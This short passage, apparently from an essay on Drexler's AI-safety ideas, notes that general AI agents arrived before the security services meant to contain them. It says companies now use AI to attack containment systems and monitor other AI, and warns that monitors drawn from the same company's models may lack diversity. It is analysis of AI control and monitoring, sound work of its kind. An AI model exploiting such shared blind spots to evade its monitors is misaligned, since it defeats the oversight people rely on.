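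Capable general agents also arrived before the superhuman security services that Drexler hoped would contain them. Companies are now building some of those defences while the agents are in use, partly by having AI attack their containment systems and monitor other AI. Drexler recommended this kind of adversarial checking, but he wanted the checkers to be diverse, and a company that relies on its own models for both jobs may have little diversity among them.
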